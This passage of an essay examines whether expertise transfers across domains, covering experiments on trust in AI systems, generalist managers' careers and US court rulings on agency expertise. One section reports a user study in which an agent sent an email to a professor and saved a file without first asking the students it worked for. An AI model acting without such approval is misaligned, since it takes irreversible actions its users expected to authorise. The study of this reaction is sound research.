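In most of these experiments, participants read about the expert's field just before they judged the expert. A voter who hears a central bank governor discuss housing may not stop to ask what central bankers are trained in, which would make the discount weaker in public life. But rivals in public life can point out the mismatch, as the finance ministry would with the chief engineer's fertiliser levy. The experiments included no such opponent, so they could also understate the discount.

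Trusting someone's opinion is also different from obeying them, and people may obey an official because of her position. Brand and colleagues cite two field studies in which prestige was more closely related to position than to knowledge. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, the men whom others named as important tended to hold formal positions but did not know more about medicinal plants. In chess, kayaking and other clubs in Cornwall, members' prestige was related to roles such as captain or secretary but not to their quiz scores. These are only correlations, and people may win such positions because others already respect them. But the findings suggest that an official could keep much of her influence on subjects she knows little about.

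The best estimates of the discount are 0.53 standard deviations, which Güngör and colleagues found for a relevant degree, and 0.93, which van Antwerpen and colleagues found for a critic from the wrong field. How much this limits an expert's power depends on how much trust she starts with. Suppose people follow an expert whenever their trust in her passes a certain level, and trust is distributed along a bell curve. If half the public would follow her within her field, between 18% and 30% would still follow her outside it. If 90% would follow her within her field, between 64% and 77% would follow her outside it. On these illustrative figures, the discount would stop most experts from taking their authority into a new field, but it might not stop the most admired ones, such as Hayek's Nobel laureates.

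## Experiments on whether trust in AI carries over between tasks

Trust transfer means relying on a source in one domain because it did well in another. It resembles the halo effect in judgments of people. People who hear a microbiologist talk about ecology can ask what she trained in, but an AI system has no degree to show where its competence ends, so users often have to judge it by what it has already done for them. If a good translation makes someone more willing to take the same system's advice about a pension, the system's influence can grow without anyone expanding its official role.

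### Which tasks people trust machines with

Earlier research mostly asked why people distrust algorithms. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, even though algorithms often outperform humans. Their six online studies included four lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) explain in *Let the Machine Decide* that people often assume algorithms will be worse at tasks humans approach with intuition or emotion.

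The tasks people will trust to a machine depend partly on how someone describes them, so machines may not be confined to calculation in the way that training confines a surgeon to surgery. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a test in which people were more likely to click on an advert for algorithmic dating advice when it presented choosing a partner as a matter for quantifiable data. A ministry could probably make an algorithm for allocating council housing more acceptable in the same way.

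### What people infer from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The researchers call the pattern of these revisions the human generalization function.

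For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those. They collected 18,972 examples. BERT's predictions suggest that people group an AI system's skills by subject, much as they do with human experts. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom hardly affected expectations about arithmetic.

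AI systems do not always fail where this grouping suggests they would. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, correctly calculated a quantity in economics but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. Such gaps can make a better model more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly limit the first to arithmetic but trust the second with all of mathematics.

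Suppose the user has 100 arithmetic questions and 50 of each kind of calculus question. She gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She gives the second model everything and gets 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as ten right answers do good, she has a net gain of 100 with the weaker model and a net loss of 350 with the stronger one.

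More generally, if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −*α*, she should use a model only when her confidence in its answer is above *α*/(1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% when a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, and 99% when it is 99 times as bad.

The researchers scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as BERT estimated them, matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569 out of 1) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392). Nearly all the weight at the 99% threshold falls on questions the model gets wrong, so these scores imply that people were on average roughly 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. This difference of about one percentage point, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, is weak evidence that stronger models mislead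 people more, but it suggests that people were hardly any better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's.

### Carrying an impression into the next task

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated assistant on three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar mistakes, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of every task, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

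Participants carried some of their confidence in the assistant from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 percentage points more confident than another participant started the next about 3 points more confident, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. Participants who thought the assistant was more accurate were also more likely to let it answer for them, so confidence carried over from an earlier task could affect what they delegated.

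Some people are more optimistic about AI in general, which would raise their estimates on every task even if trust did not carry over between tasks. The 3-point estimate allows for lasting differences between participants, so optimism is unlikely to explain all of it. A harder problem is that the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a poor performance from the effect of having just done a grammar task.

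### After a visible mistake

Success in one domain may extend a system's influence, but a mistake might limit it. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people stake a bonus on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

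Mistakes also affect expectations about other questions. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the average chance that someone would revise an estimate, as estimated by BERT, was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Biswas and colleagues cite evidence that distrust also spreads to other systems. In experiments by Richardson and colleagues, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI system behave harmfully generalised their distrust to all AI systems, more strongly than from one human to others.

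Biswas and colleagues' participants reacted less sharply to mistakes than Dietvorst's did. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven of ten earlier answers right. After one mistake, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would lower her estimate to 64% (7 out of 11). Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule implies, which would leave her at about 67%. They may have reacted more calmly because they gave an estimate after every answer, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to choose between a machine and a person.

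A single mistake may therefore greatly reduce trust in an AI when a human alternative is available, but reduce it only a little when users can consult a long record of its performance. Neither reaction would do much to limit trust in a system that rarely made mistakes its users could see.

### Advice on moral questions

Moral advice is a hard test of trust transfer because it is very different from the calculations people expect machines to do well. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people were significantly more averse to artificial moral advisers than to human ones.

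Yet people often rate AI advice highly when they read it. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, asked 404 people to compare answers to social dilemmas, and the participants judged ChatGPT's more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral judgments without telling them the source, and the participants rated GPT-4's higher than those of university students.

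Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They asked 900 people to rate the advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, GPT-4o's advice scored higher for morality, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and correctness, and about the same for nuance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes GPT-4o's advantage as slight.

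These ratings measure perceived expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that there is no reason to think an online rater's quick verdict is more reliable than Appiah's long thought. Raters may also be responding to style. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, and The Decoder reports that this could explain part of its advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, also attributes the higher ratings in their study to style.

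*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested whether reading the advice overcomes the aversion. The study divided 642 people into three groups and gave them dilemmas from Appiah's column. The first group saw only the dilemmas, and preferred to hear from an AI system in 27.4% of cases. The second read advice from both Appiah and GPT-4, with the sources labelled, and preferred GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases. The third read the same advice without labels and preferred GPT-4's in 53.7%.

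The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the second said which piece of advice was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the 7-point gap between them is a better measure of how much the label "AI" reduces people's preference for the advice. That gap is small compared with the 72.6% who wanted to hear from a human before reading any advice.

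In Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found both equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. In a second study, the model's past performance did not affect how persuasive it was. Participants seem to have judged each response separately. This is evidence against trust transfer on moral questions, but it is not very reassuring, because it suggests that a system can influence people's moral judgments without first earning their trust elsewhere.

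### An agent that sends the email

The systems in all these experiments could do no more than give an answer. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can search and write files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science students used it for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how well OpenClaw had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask for approval before acting.

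| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Choose the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email and wanted much more control over that task. The researchers had expected the assignment to have the highest stakes, since a student could lose marks by submitting the wrong file. But the agent only identified the file, which the student could check before submitting, whereas the email went to another person and could not be recalled.

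All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, where a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. Similarly, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder, even though the schedule was useful.

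The study is weaker evidence that students objected to unauthorised action more than to wrong output. The researchers did not deliberately make the agent produce wrong output, so the students had few serious mistakes to object to. The email also had the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the lost trust. At least one student objected even though he had told the agent to send the email. He thought it should have stopped for a review first, because he might have wanted to change something.

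The researchers conclude that users set their trust task by task. But average trust in the other four tasks was nearly the same, between 3.80 and 3.95. Students may have formed one general impression of the agent and made an exception for the email. With only 20 people and one task of this kind, the study cannot rule that out.

### Confidence and permission

The students' reaction is compatible with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over their opinion of how competent a system is, while deciding separately for each task how much freedom to give it. The designs of the two experiments fit this explanation. Biswas and colleagues asked for estimates of accuracy and told participants the right answer every time. A wrong choice cost them at most part of a small bonus. The students had to judge for themselves whether the agent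 had done well, and they were reacting to what it did as well as what it knew. (Their stakes were partly imaginary too, since the agent used a test email account and made-up documents.)

Under Vafa's threshold, both patterns can occur in the same person. Suppose success at answering questions about pictures raises someone's confidence in an assistant's travel planning from 70% to 80%. If a bad itinerary does three times as much harm as a good one does good, her threshold is 75%, so the carry-over leads her to delegate. If a badly judged email to her professor does 19 times as much harm as a good one does good, her threshold is 95%. The same rise in confidence would not change her decision about the email, and she would seem to be judging the assistant task by task.

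Feedback probably matters too. In Vafa's survey, people saw one answer from an unnamed model and usually did not change their other expectations. Biswas's participants saw ten results from one assistant before moving on, which gave them much more reason to form a general opinion of it.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that the system's role matters. They built three AI advisers around each participant's values. One recommended the option those values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value, another gave reasons the participant shared but recommended the opposite option, and a third matched the participant on both. The 121 participants saw all three respond to eight moral dilemmas, then chose whether to use one of them for new tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted,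 and in 38% when it would act for them.

Participants had seen the same advisers throughout, so a lower opinion of the advisers' competence probably doesn't explain the increase. But the tasks were hypothetical, and people might allow a real agent to do more or less. Even for action, participants picked one of the advisers in 62% of choices.

### When the system really is good at both

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because they assume that performance on one task is unrelated to performance on the next. This assumption was reasonable for their simulation, where they fixed the accuracy of each task in advance, but it is less reasonable for real systems, whose benchmark scores are strongly correlated. The average correlation is 0.79, so someone who learned that an unfamiliar model was one standard deviation above average on one benchmark should expect it to be about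 0.79 standard deviations above average on another.

In the experiment, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence after one task raised starting confidence in the next by about a third of a standard deviation. The comparison with the benchmarks is rough, because the benchmark figure describes differences between models and the experiment's figure describes differences between people's opinions. But it suggests that users who move between tasks like those in the benchmarks may carry over too little trust as easily as too much.

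Vafa and colleagues proved that even if one model can answer everything another can, the weaker model does better under some pattern of use. This result also has a limit, because the proof excludes a model that answers every question correctly. In the earlier example, if the stronger model could also do single-variable calculus, the user would be correct to trust it with all of mathematics and would get 200 right answers out of 200.

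Biswas and colleagues recommend showing users how reliable a system is in each domain, so that its good grammar does not lead them to trust it undeservedly in travel planning. Accurate information of this kind would limit the influence of a narrow expert but help a general-purpose delegate extend its influence. It would protect a water authority from a system that knew little about farm prices, but if the system forecast prices better than the finance ministry, officials would have a good reason to follow it there too.

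The wish to approve actions may last longer, because it does not depend entirely on doubts about competence. A person can think an email is well written and still want to decide whether to send it. But some of this caution comes from fear of mistakes, and would fade if confidence rose above the threshold. The student who wanted to review his email had a reason between these two, since even a very capable agent may not know what he would prefer to leave out.

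Officials who trust an AI's nitrate forecasts can find out whether they were right to trust it on food prices too. If they also trusted it on moral questions, they would still face McGrath's problem of identifying moral experts.

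## Career records of managers who moved between industries

Some senior civil servants and company managers have long claimed that they can run any organisation without being expert in what it does, and others have given them wide power on that basis. Their careers are a rough test of the claim.

### The all-rounder in government

In 1854 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay led a committee on recruiting officials for British India. The committee argued that men who studied subjects unconnected with any profession until 21 or 22 would generally do better, in every profession, than men who began specialised training at 18. The Northcote–Trevelyan report, published the same year, recommended competitive examinations for the civil service at home, where many officials owed their posts to patronage. A graduate in Greek and Latin could then enter a ministry and spend his career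 moving between subjects he had never studied.

Macaulay's argument depends on far transfer, the idea that learning in one field improves performance in unrelated ones, for which later experiments found little support. The examinations may still have picked able people, even if Latin taught them nothing useful about railways.

The Fulton Committee, which reported on the British civil service in 1968, complained that the service still idealised the "gifted layman", who moved often from job to job and could supposedly take a practical view of any problem. Engineers and scientists gave advice, while generalists mostly kept control of policy and money. The committee wanted administrators to specialise in either economic or social work, and specialists to have a better chance of reaching the top posts. Lord Simey, one of its members, dissented from the opening chapter, which he thought unfair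 to the service. Harold Wilson's government accepted many of the proposals but refused to favour recruits with relevant degrees.

Neither side could show which kind of official governed better. The committee had testimony, surveys and a team of management consultants, but no measure of whether departments run by specialists produced better policy. The generalists also had their own expertise in how ministers, parliament and the Treasury worked. Their critics could reasonably reply that this didn't qualify them to overrule an engineer about a bridge.

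### Companies that bought anything

American managers made a similar claim in the 1960s, when conglomerates (companies that own unrelated businesses) became fashionable, partly because competition law made it hard to buy a rival. Under Harold Geneen, the telephone company ITT bought more than 300 businesses, including Avis car rental, Sheraton hotels and the maker of Wonder Bread. Geneen's admirers thought good financial controls would work in any industry.

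The economist John Matsusaka found in *Takeover Motives during the Conglomerate Merger Wave* (1993) that a buyer's share price tended to rise when it announced a purchase outside its own industry. The gains went to buyers that kept the acquired company's managers, so investors may have valued the combination of general and specialist skill. But David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer estimated in 1987 that buyers later sold off about a third of the businesses they had acquired in the 1960s and early 1970s.

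In the 1990s several economists reported that diversified companies were worth less than their parts would be as separate companies. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek put this "conglomerate discount" at about 15% for 1986 to 1991. These studies relied on the business segments that companies chose to report in their accounts. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, checked those segments against census records of every workplace, using 12,708 annual observations of companies from 1989 to 1996. The average company reported 1.7 segments but had 7.9 lines of business in the census.

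Switching from company accounts to census data reversed the result. Villalonga used Tobin's *q*, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Diversified companies had a *q* 0.18 lower than comparable specialised companies in the accounts, but 0.28 higher in the census. One of her explanations was that investors pay extra for companies in related lines of business and less for true conglomerates. If so, the premium doesn't support Geneen's admirers, who believed in managing unrelated businesses.

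Hund, Monk and Tice, in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, found a different problem in data from 1977 to 2016. The usual method compares diversified companies with specialised ones that are on average 15 times smaller, and smaller companies tend to have a higher market value relative to sales. For example, companies with $400 million in sales were worth about 1.60 times that amount, while those with $200 million were worth about 1.78 times their sales. Comparing the first group with the second produces a discount of 10.7% even if diversification has no effect. When the researchers applied the method to large specialised companies, they found nearly the same discount.

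The two critiques disagree about whether the discount reflects the kind of company that diversifies. In another paper, Villalonga (2004) corrected for this in three ways and the discount disappeared, while Hund and colleagues found that a similar correction hardly changed it in their larger sample. Neither critique supports the view that diversification usually destroys value. But a company's value is a poor measure of general managerial skill, because a conglomerate can leave each division to someone who knows the business.

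### What boards pay for

In *Generalists versus Specialists* (2012), Custódio, Ferreira and Matos examined the careers of 4,451 chief executives of listed American companies from 1993 to 2007. They scored each executive's breadth of experience from the number of positions, companies and industries on their CV, whether they had been a chief executive elsewhere, and whether they had worked for a company with several divisions. After controlling for differences such as company size and education, they found that executives with scores above the median earned about 19% more than those below it, or roughly $850,000 a year. Replacing a specialist with a generalist from outside raised the chief executive's pay by about 27%.

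Boards therefore believed that broad experience was worth paying for. But the researchers found no significant relation between breadth and either profits or share returns. They suggest that generalists may add value and take it as pay, leaving shareholders no better off. Alternatively, boards may overpay for an impressive CV, or the tests may have been too weak to detect a real benefit.

Boards were somewhat cautious about the claim. The premium for generalist CEOs was about 5% in salary and bonuses but 23% in shares and options, which lose value if the company does badly. *Generalist versus Specialist CEOs* (Liu, Shi and Wei, 2019) predicts this caution, arguing that generalists can exaggerate their ability more than specialists, so boards tie generalists' pay more closely to results.

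### Why a good manager can look like a bad one

Custódio and colleagues found that less profitable companies were more likely to appoint a generalist, so comparing the profits of companies run by generalists and specialists could hide a real benefit of hiring generalists. The invented figures below assume that a generalist adds two percentage points to any company's return on assets.

| Company | Return under a specialist | Return under a generalist | Share of specialists working there | Share of generalists working there |
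|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 2% | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| Healthy | 10% | 12% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | 8.4% | 5.6% | | |

The generalists look 2.8 points worse, although every company would do better under a generalist. The bias can also make generalists look better than they are, if the most successful companies attract the executives with the best CVs.

Companies don't choose managers at random, but researchers can follow the same managers through several similar organisations, or study departures that had nothing to do with the company's fortunes. In *Are Generalists Beneficial to Corporate Shareholders?*, Betzer, Lee and colleagues studied 164 sudden deaths of senior executives, 101 of them chief executives. A company's share price fell by 2.3 percentage points more for each standard deviation of breadth in the dead chief executive's experience, an extra loss of $23 million for a company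 worth $1 billion. The pattern also held in 345 other departures unrelated to the company's condition, such as planned retirements. Companies whose new chief executive had narrower experience than the old one tended to have weaker profits afterwards.

These results are the best evidence that general managers are worth something to shareholders, and the later profits suggest that investors were not simply mistaken. However, chance decided only when these executives left. Boards had chosen them, presumably for jobs that suited them. The results are therefore compatible with a generalist being very valuable at a sprawling industrial company and useless at a small software firm.

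### After General Electric

General Electric made jet engines and light bulbs and owned a television network, and other companies eagerly hired the managers it trained. In *Are Leaders Portable?* (2006), Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied 20 General Electric executives who left between 1989 and 2001 to lead other companies. According to Workforce, the hiring company's share price jumped in 17 of the 20 cases, and the average gain across the group was $1.1 billion.

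Managers' performance after a move depended on how well their experience fitted the new job. Someone who had cut costs at General Electric might do well at a company that needed cost-cutting but badly at one that needed to grow. BTS's *Leadership Is Relentlessly Contextual* (2017) reports that when the experience fitted, the company's shares beat the return investors would normally expect by 14.1% a year. Groysberg and colleagues found that when it did not fit, the shares fell short of that return by about 40% a year.

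Some of the executives' skill also depended on their old employer. Fortune's *Get Me a CEO from GE!* (2005) describes Matt Espe, who moved to the office-equipment company IKON after 22 years at General Electric. He was used to managers who brought bad news to meetings and argued it out. At IKON he felt that his managers were trying to hide problems from him, and he lost his temper in a few reviews.

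With only 20 executives, a few disasters could account for much of the gap between good and bad fits. A bad fit is also easier to recognise once the results are known. Robert Nardelli, for example, left General Electric for Home Depot, whose shares fell 8% during his tenure while those of its main rival, Lowe's, rose 180%. Custódio and colleagues conclude that his general skills were a bad match for a retailer. The board that hired him presumably thought otherwise, and a theory of fit helps a board only if it can identify bad matches in advance.

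Larger studies of outside hires have had mixed results. Jalal and Prezas studied 528 companies that hired a chief executive from outside the company between 1993 and 2009, according to strategy+business. On at least some measures, the 216 that hired from their own industry had higher average returns than the 312 that hired from another, which suggests that knowing the industry helps.

Hamori et al. (2015) found that experience can also hinder chief executives. Those who moved straight from one top job to another performed worse than first-time chief executives, as did those who had previously led a company in the same or a related industry. Management-Issues' *The CEO Experience Trap* reports that return on assets was 48% lower over three years under those who moved directly. The researchers suggest that these executives had to unlearn what had worked before. Selection is another possible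 explanation, since a company that hires another company's chief executive may already be in trouble.

### Doctors and managers in charge of hospitals

Some hospitals are led by doctors and others by professional managers, which allows a comparison. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) looked up the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart surgery. Hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer care, doctors led 33 of the top 50 hospitals and 18 of the next 50.

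Goodall warned that this does not show that doctors are better leaders, because the best hospitals may seek out doctors, or doctors may prefer to work there. Part of the quality score also came from a hospital's reputation among physicians, who might think more highly of hospitals run by physicians.

A reform in Chile provides stronger evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied what happened when the country introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for the heads of public hospitals. Patient deaths fell by 8%, and a change in the kind of patients treated did not explain the fall. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. Because the reform changed who got the jobs, the result is less likely to reflect good hospitals attracting better leaders.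 It does not isolate the effect of training, though, since higher pay may also have attracted people who were better in other ways.

The two findings are compatible if running a hospital takes knowledge of both medicine and management. A doctor who studied management could have both. On this reading, people have to learn management, and a brilliant surgeon who takes over a hospital without learning it is working partly outside their expertise.

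### Ron Johnson at J. C. Penney

Ron Johnson built Apple's chain of shops, which became some of the most profitable in the world for their size. When the American department store J. C. Penney announced in June 2011 that he would become its chief executive, its shares rose by about 17% in a day, before he had started the job.

J. C. Penney had trained its customers to wait for coupons and sales. Johnson thought these discounts were dishonest and confusing, and in early 2012 he replaced most of them with steady lower prices. He also planned to divide each store into about 100 small branded shops. Colleagues suggested trying the new prices in a few stores first, but he reportedly answered that Apple hadn't tested its ideas either.

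Customers who enjoyed hunting for bargains stopped coming. Sales fell about 25% in the first year, from $17.3 billion to $13.0 billion, and the company lost nearly $1 billion. The board dismissed him in April 2013, after about 17 months, and brought back his predecessor.

Johnson stayed in retail when he moved from Apple to J. C. Penney, and before Apple he had been a senior executive at Target, which sells clothes and household goods at low prices. The important difference was that Apple sold products people wanted badly enough to pay a fixed price, while shoppers could find clothes like J. C. Penney's in many other places. A board that asked only whether he knew retail would have missed this difference. J. C. Penney's sales had been falling before he arrived, so a more cautious executive in his place might have failed too, but probably not as quickly.

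### Power before proof

Managerial skill seems to transfer, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The evidence from the sudden deaths and the Chilean reform suggests that broad experience and management training have value. The records of the General Electric executives and Johnson suggest that this value depends on how closely the new job resembles the old one, as it does in laboratory studies of transfer. Even successful moves do not establish that one person was competent in many domains, because a chief executive can hire people who know what she does not.

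People gained power by claiming general competence well before anyone had demonstrated it. British generalists held most of the senior posts for a century without anyone comparing their results with those of specialists. When companies hired General Electric's managers, investors added billions of dollars to the companies' value before the managers had done anything there. This weakens the argument that narrow competence limits expert power. Listeners may discount a microbiologist's views on ecology because they fall outside her field, but they can't discount a generalist's views for that reason, since a generalist claims no particular field.

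The power was easier to take back in business than in government. Falling sales exposed Johnson's mistake within months, and his board had the authority to remove him. A civil servant's bad advice on housing might take decades to show its effects. By then he would have moved to another department, and no single figure would measure how much of the damage he had caused.

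## Court rulings and the division of power among specialist bodies

Ministries stay specialised even though a generalist official may move from housing to defence. A housing ministry employs surveyors and planners, few of whom could run a navy. This division of expertise limits each ministry's power even where no constitution requires such a limit.

### A separation that nobody had to write down

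A body that lacks the staff, records and equipment for another body's work cannot easily take it over. If a water authority announced that it would collect income tax, it would have no tax returns to check and no inspectors to check them. Other bodies can also contest its claims, as the finance ministry could with the chief engineer's fertiliser levy, and they often have a motive to do so. The agriculture ministry, for example, would hear complaints from farmers if the engineer misjudged the levy's effects.

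James Madison, one of the main architects of the American Constitution, wanted to separate powers, but he warned in *Federalist* No. 48 (1788) that defining each branch's powers on paper would not stop one branch from taking over another's. In No. 51 he proposed giving the people in each branch both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. A president can veto a bill, for example, and will want to if it weakens his office.

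Madison's separation of powers relies on legal rules rather than differences in skill. Many presidents had served in Congress and could do either job, so the Constitution has to forbid members of Congress from holding executive office at the same time. Tax inspectors and heart surgeons don't need a similar rule to keep their roles separate, because tax inspectors lack the skills to perform surgery.

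The American lawyer Neal Katyal argued in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) that rival departments can provide some of Madison's checks within the executive branch. The State and Defense Departments, for instance, know different things about a foreign crisis and may give the president conflicting advice. This check is weaker than Madison's because a president can overrule both departments but cannot overrule Congress in the same way.

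Governments can also give several tasks to one body. Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. When these aims conflicted, the commission settled the matter internally, and critics complained that it favored promotion over safety. A 1974 law split up the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff had no duty to promote the industry.

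Advice from a rival body can change what an agency does. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied the federal commission that licenses hydroelectric dams. After a 1986 law gave more weight to the recommendations of wildlife agencies, the commission paid more attention to the environment. The same law also required the commission to give environmental aims equal consideration, so the wildlife agencies' advice may not fully explain the change.

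Dividing government this way has drawbacks. In 2022 the United States had about 52,000 single-purpose local governments, such as school, water and fire districts. Christopher Berry argued in *Imperfect Union* (2009) that where many of these overlap, residents pay more tax without getting better services, because each district responds mainly to the people who want what it provides. Single-purpose bodies also struggle with problems that fall under several of them, such as nitrate. A general-purpose delegate would be attractive partly because it could handle such a problem as a whole.

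### Assisted suicide and the Attorney General

When a body claims power outside its speciality, judges may have to decide how far a vague law extends. The US Supreme Court has several times treated a body's lack of expertise as evidence that Congress did not give it the power it claimed.

Oregon's voters legalised assisted suicide in 1994, allowing doctors to prescribe a lethal dose of drugs to terminally ill patients who asked for one. In 2004, 37 patients died this way. The federal Controlled Substances Act also covered the drugs, and a regulation required every prescription to have a "legitimate medical purpose". In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that assisting suicide was not such a purpose, apparently without consulting anyone outside his department. Doctors who continued could lose their registration to prescribe these drugs and could face prosecution.

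In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to reject a rule issued by Attorney General John Ashcroft. Congress had let the Attorney General make rules about registering doctors and controlling drugs, but the majority did not think this power extended to deciding what counts as proper medicine. Justice Anthony Kennedy also pointed out that under the Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General decides which drugs to restrict but must accept the health secretary's findings on scientific and medical matters. Kennedy inferred that Congress was unwilling to leave medical judgments to "an executive official who lacks medical expertise". The government argued that Ashcroft had made a legal judgment rather than a medical one, but his rule relied heavily on medical opinion.

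Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, drew the opposite conclusion from the same division of work. Congress had given the health secretary a role in restricting drugs and treating addiction but had not mentioned him in the provisions on registering doctors, so Scalia thought it probably wanted him to have no role there. He also denied that the legitimacy of assisted suicide was a medical question. He thought it rested on "a naked value judgment", much as Weber thought that medicine cannot establish whether doctors should prolong a dying patient's life. If Scalia was right, medical expertise gave nobody a better claim to decide, so a lack of it was no reason to deny anyone the decision.

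### Tax officials and health insurance

In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to defer to an agency because it lacked expertise, but still upheld the agency's decision. The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits to people who bought health insurance through an exchange "established by the State". In 34 states, the federal government had set up the exchange instead. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, decided that people in those states could also get the credits.

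Courts at that time normally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. Chief Justice John Roberts refused to apply it, partly because the tax agency had no expertise in designing health insurance policy. He interpreted the law himself and agreed with the agency, reasoning that insurance markets in those states could collapse without the credits. Scalia again dissented because he thought the words "established by the State" were clear and left no ambiguity for any expert to resolve.

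### Two vaccine rules on one day

On 13 January 2022 the court decided two cases about covid-19 vaccination. It rejected a rule for large employers by six votes to three and upheld one for health care workers by five votes to four (Somin, 2022, *A Major Question of Power*).

The first rule, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), told employers with at least 100 staff to require workers to get vaccinated or else wear masks and take weekly tests. OSHA relied on its power to issue emergency standards when employees face "grave danger" from harmful agents or new hazards. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority replied that the law covers "occupational" hazards, whereas people could catch covid at home, at school or at a football match. They added that public health in general "falls outside of OSHA's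 sphere of expertise". They would have allowed narrower rules for laboratories that handle the virus or for especially crowded workplaces.

The three dissenting justices answered that OSHA employs scientists, doctors and other public health experts, and that its rules on fire and drinking water deal with dangers people also face outside work. If expertise mattered, they argued, the Court should have deferred to OSHA, because the agency knew more than the judges did about protecting workers. The majority offered no evidence about what OSHA's staff knew. They seem to have inferred the agency's expertise from the wording of its statute. If so, their point about expertise adds little to their point about the wording.

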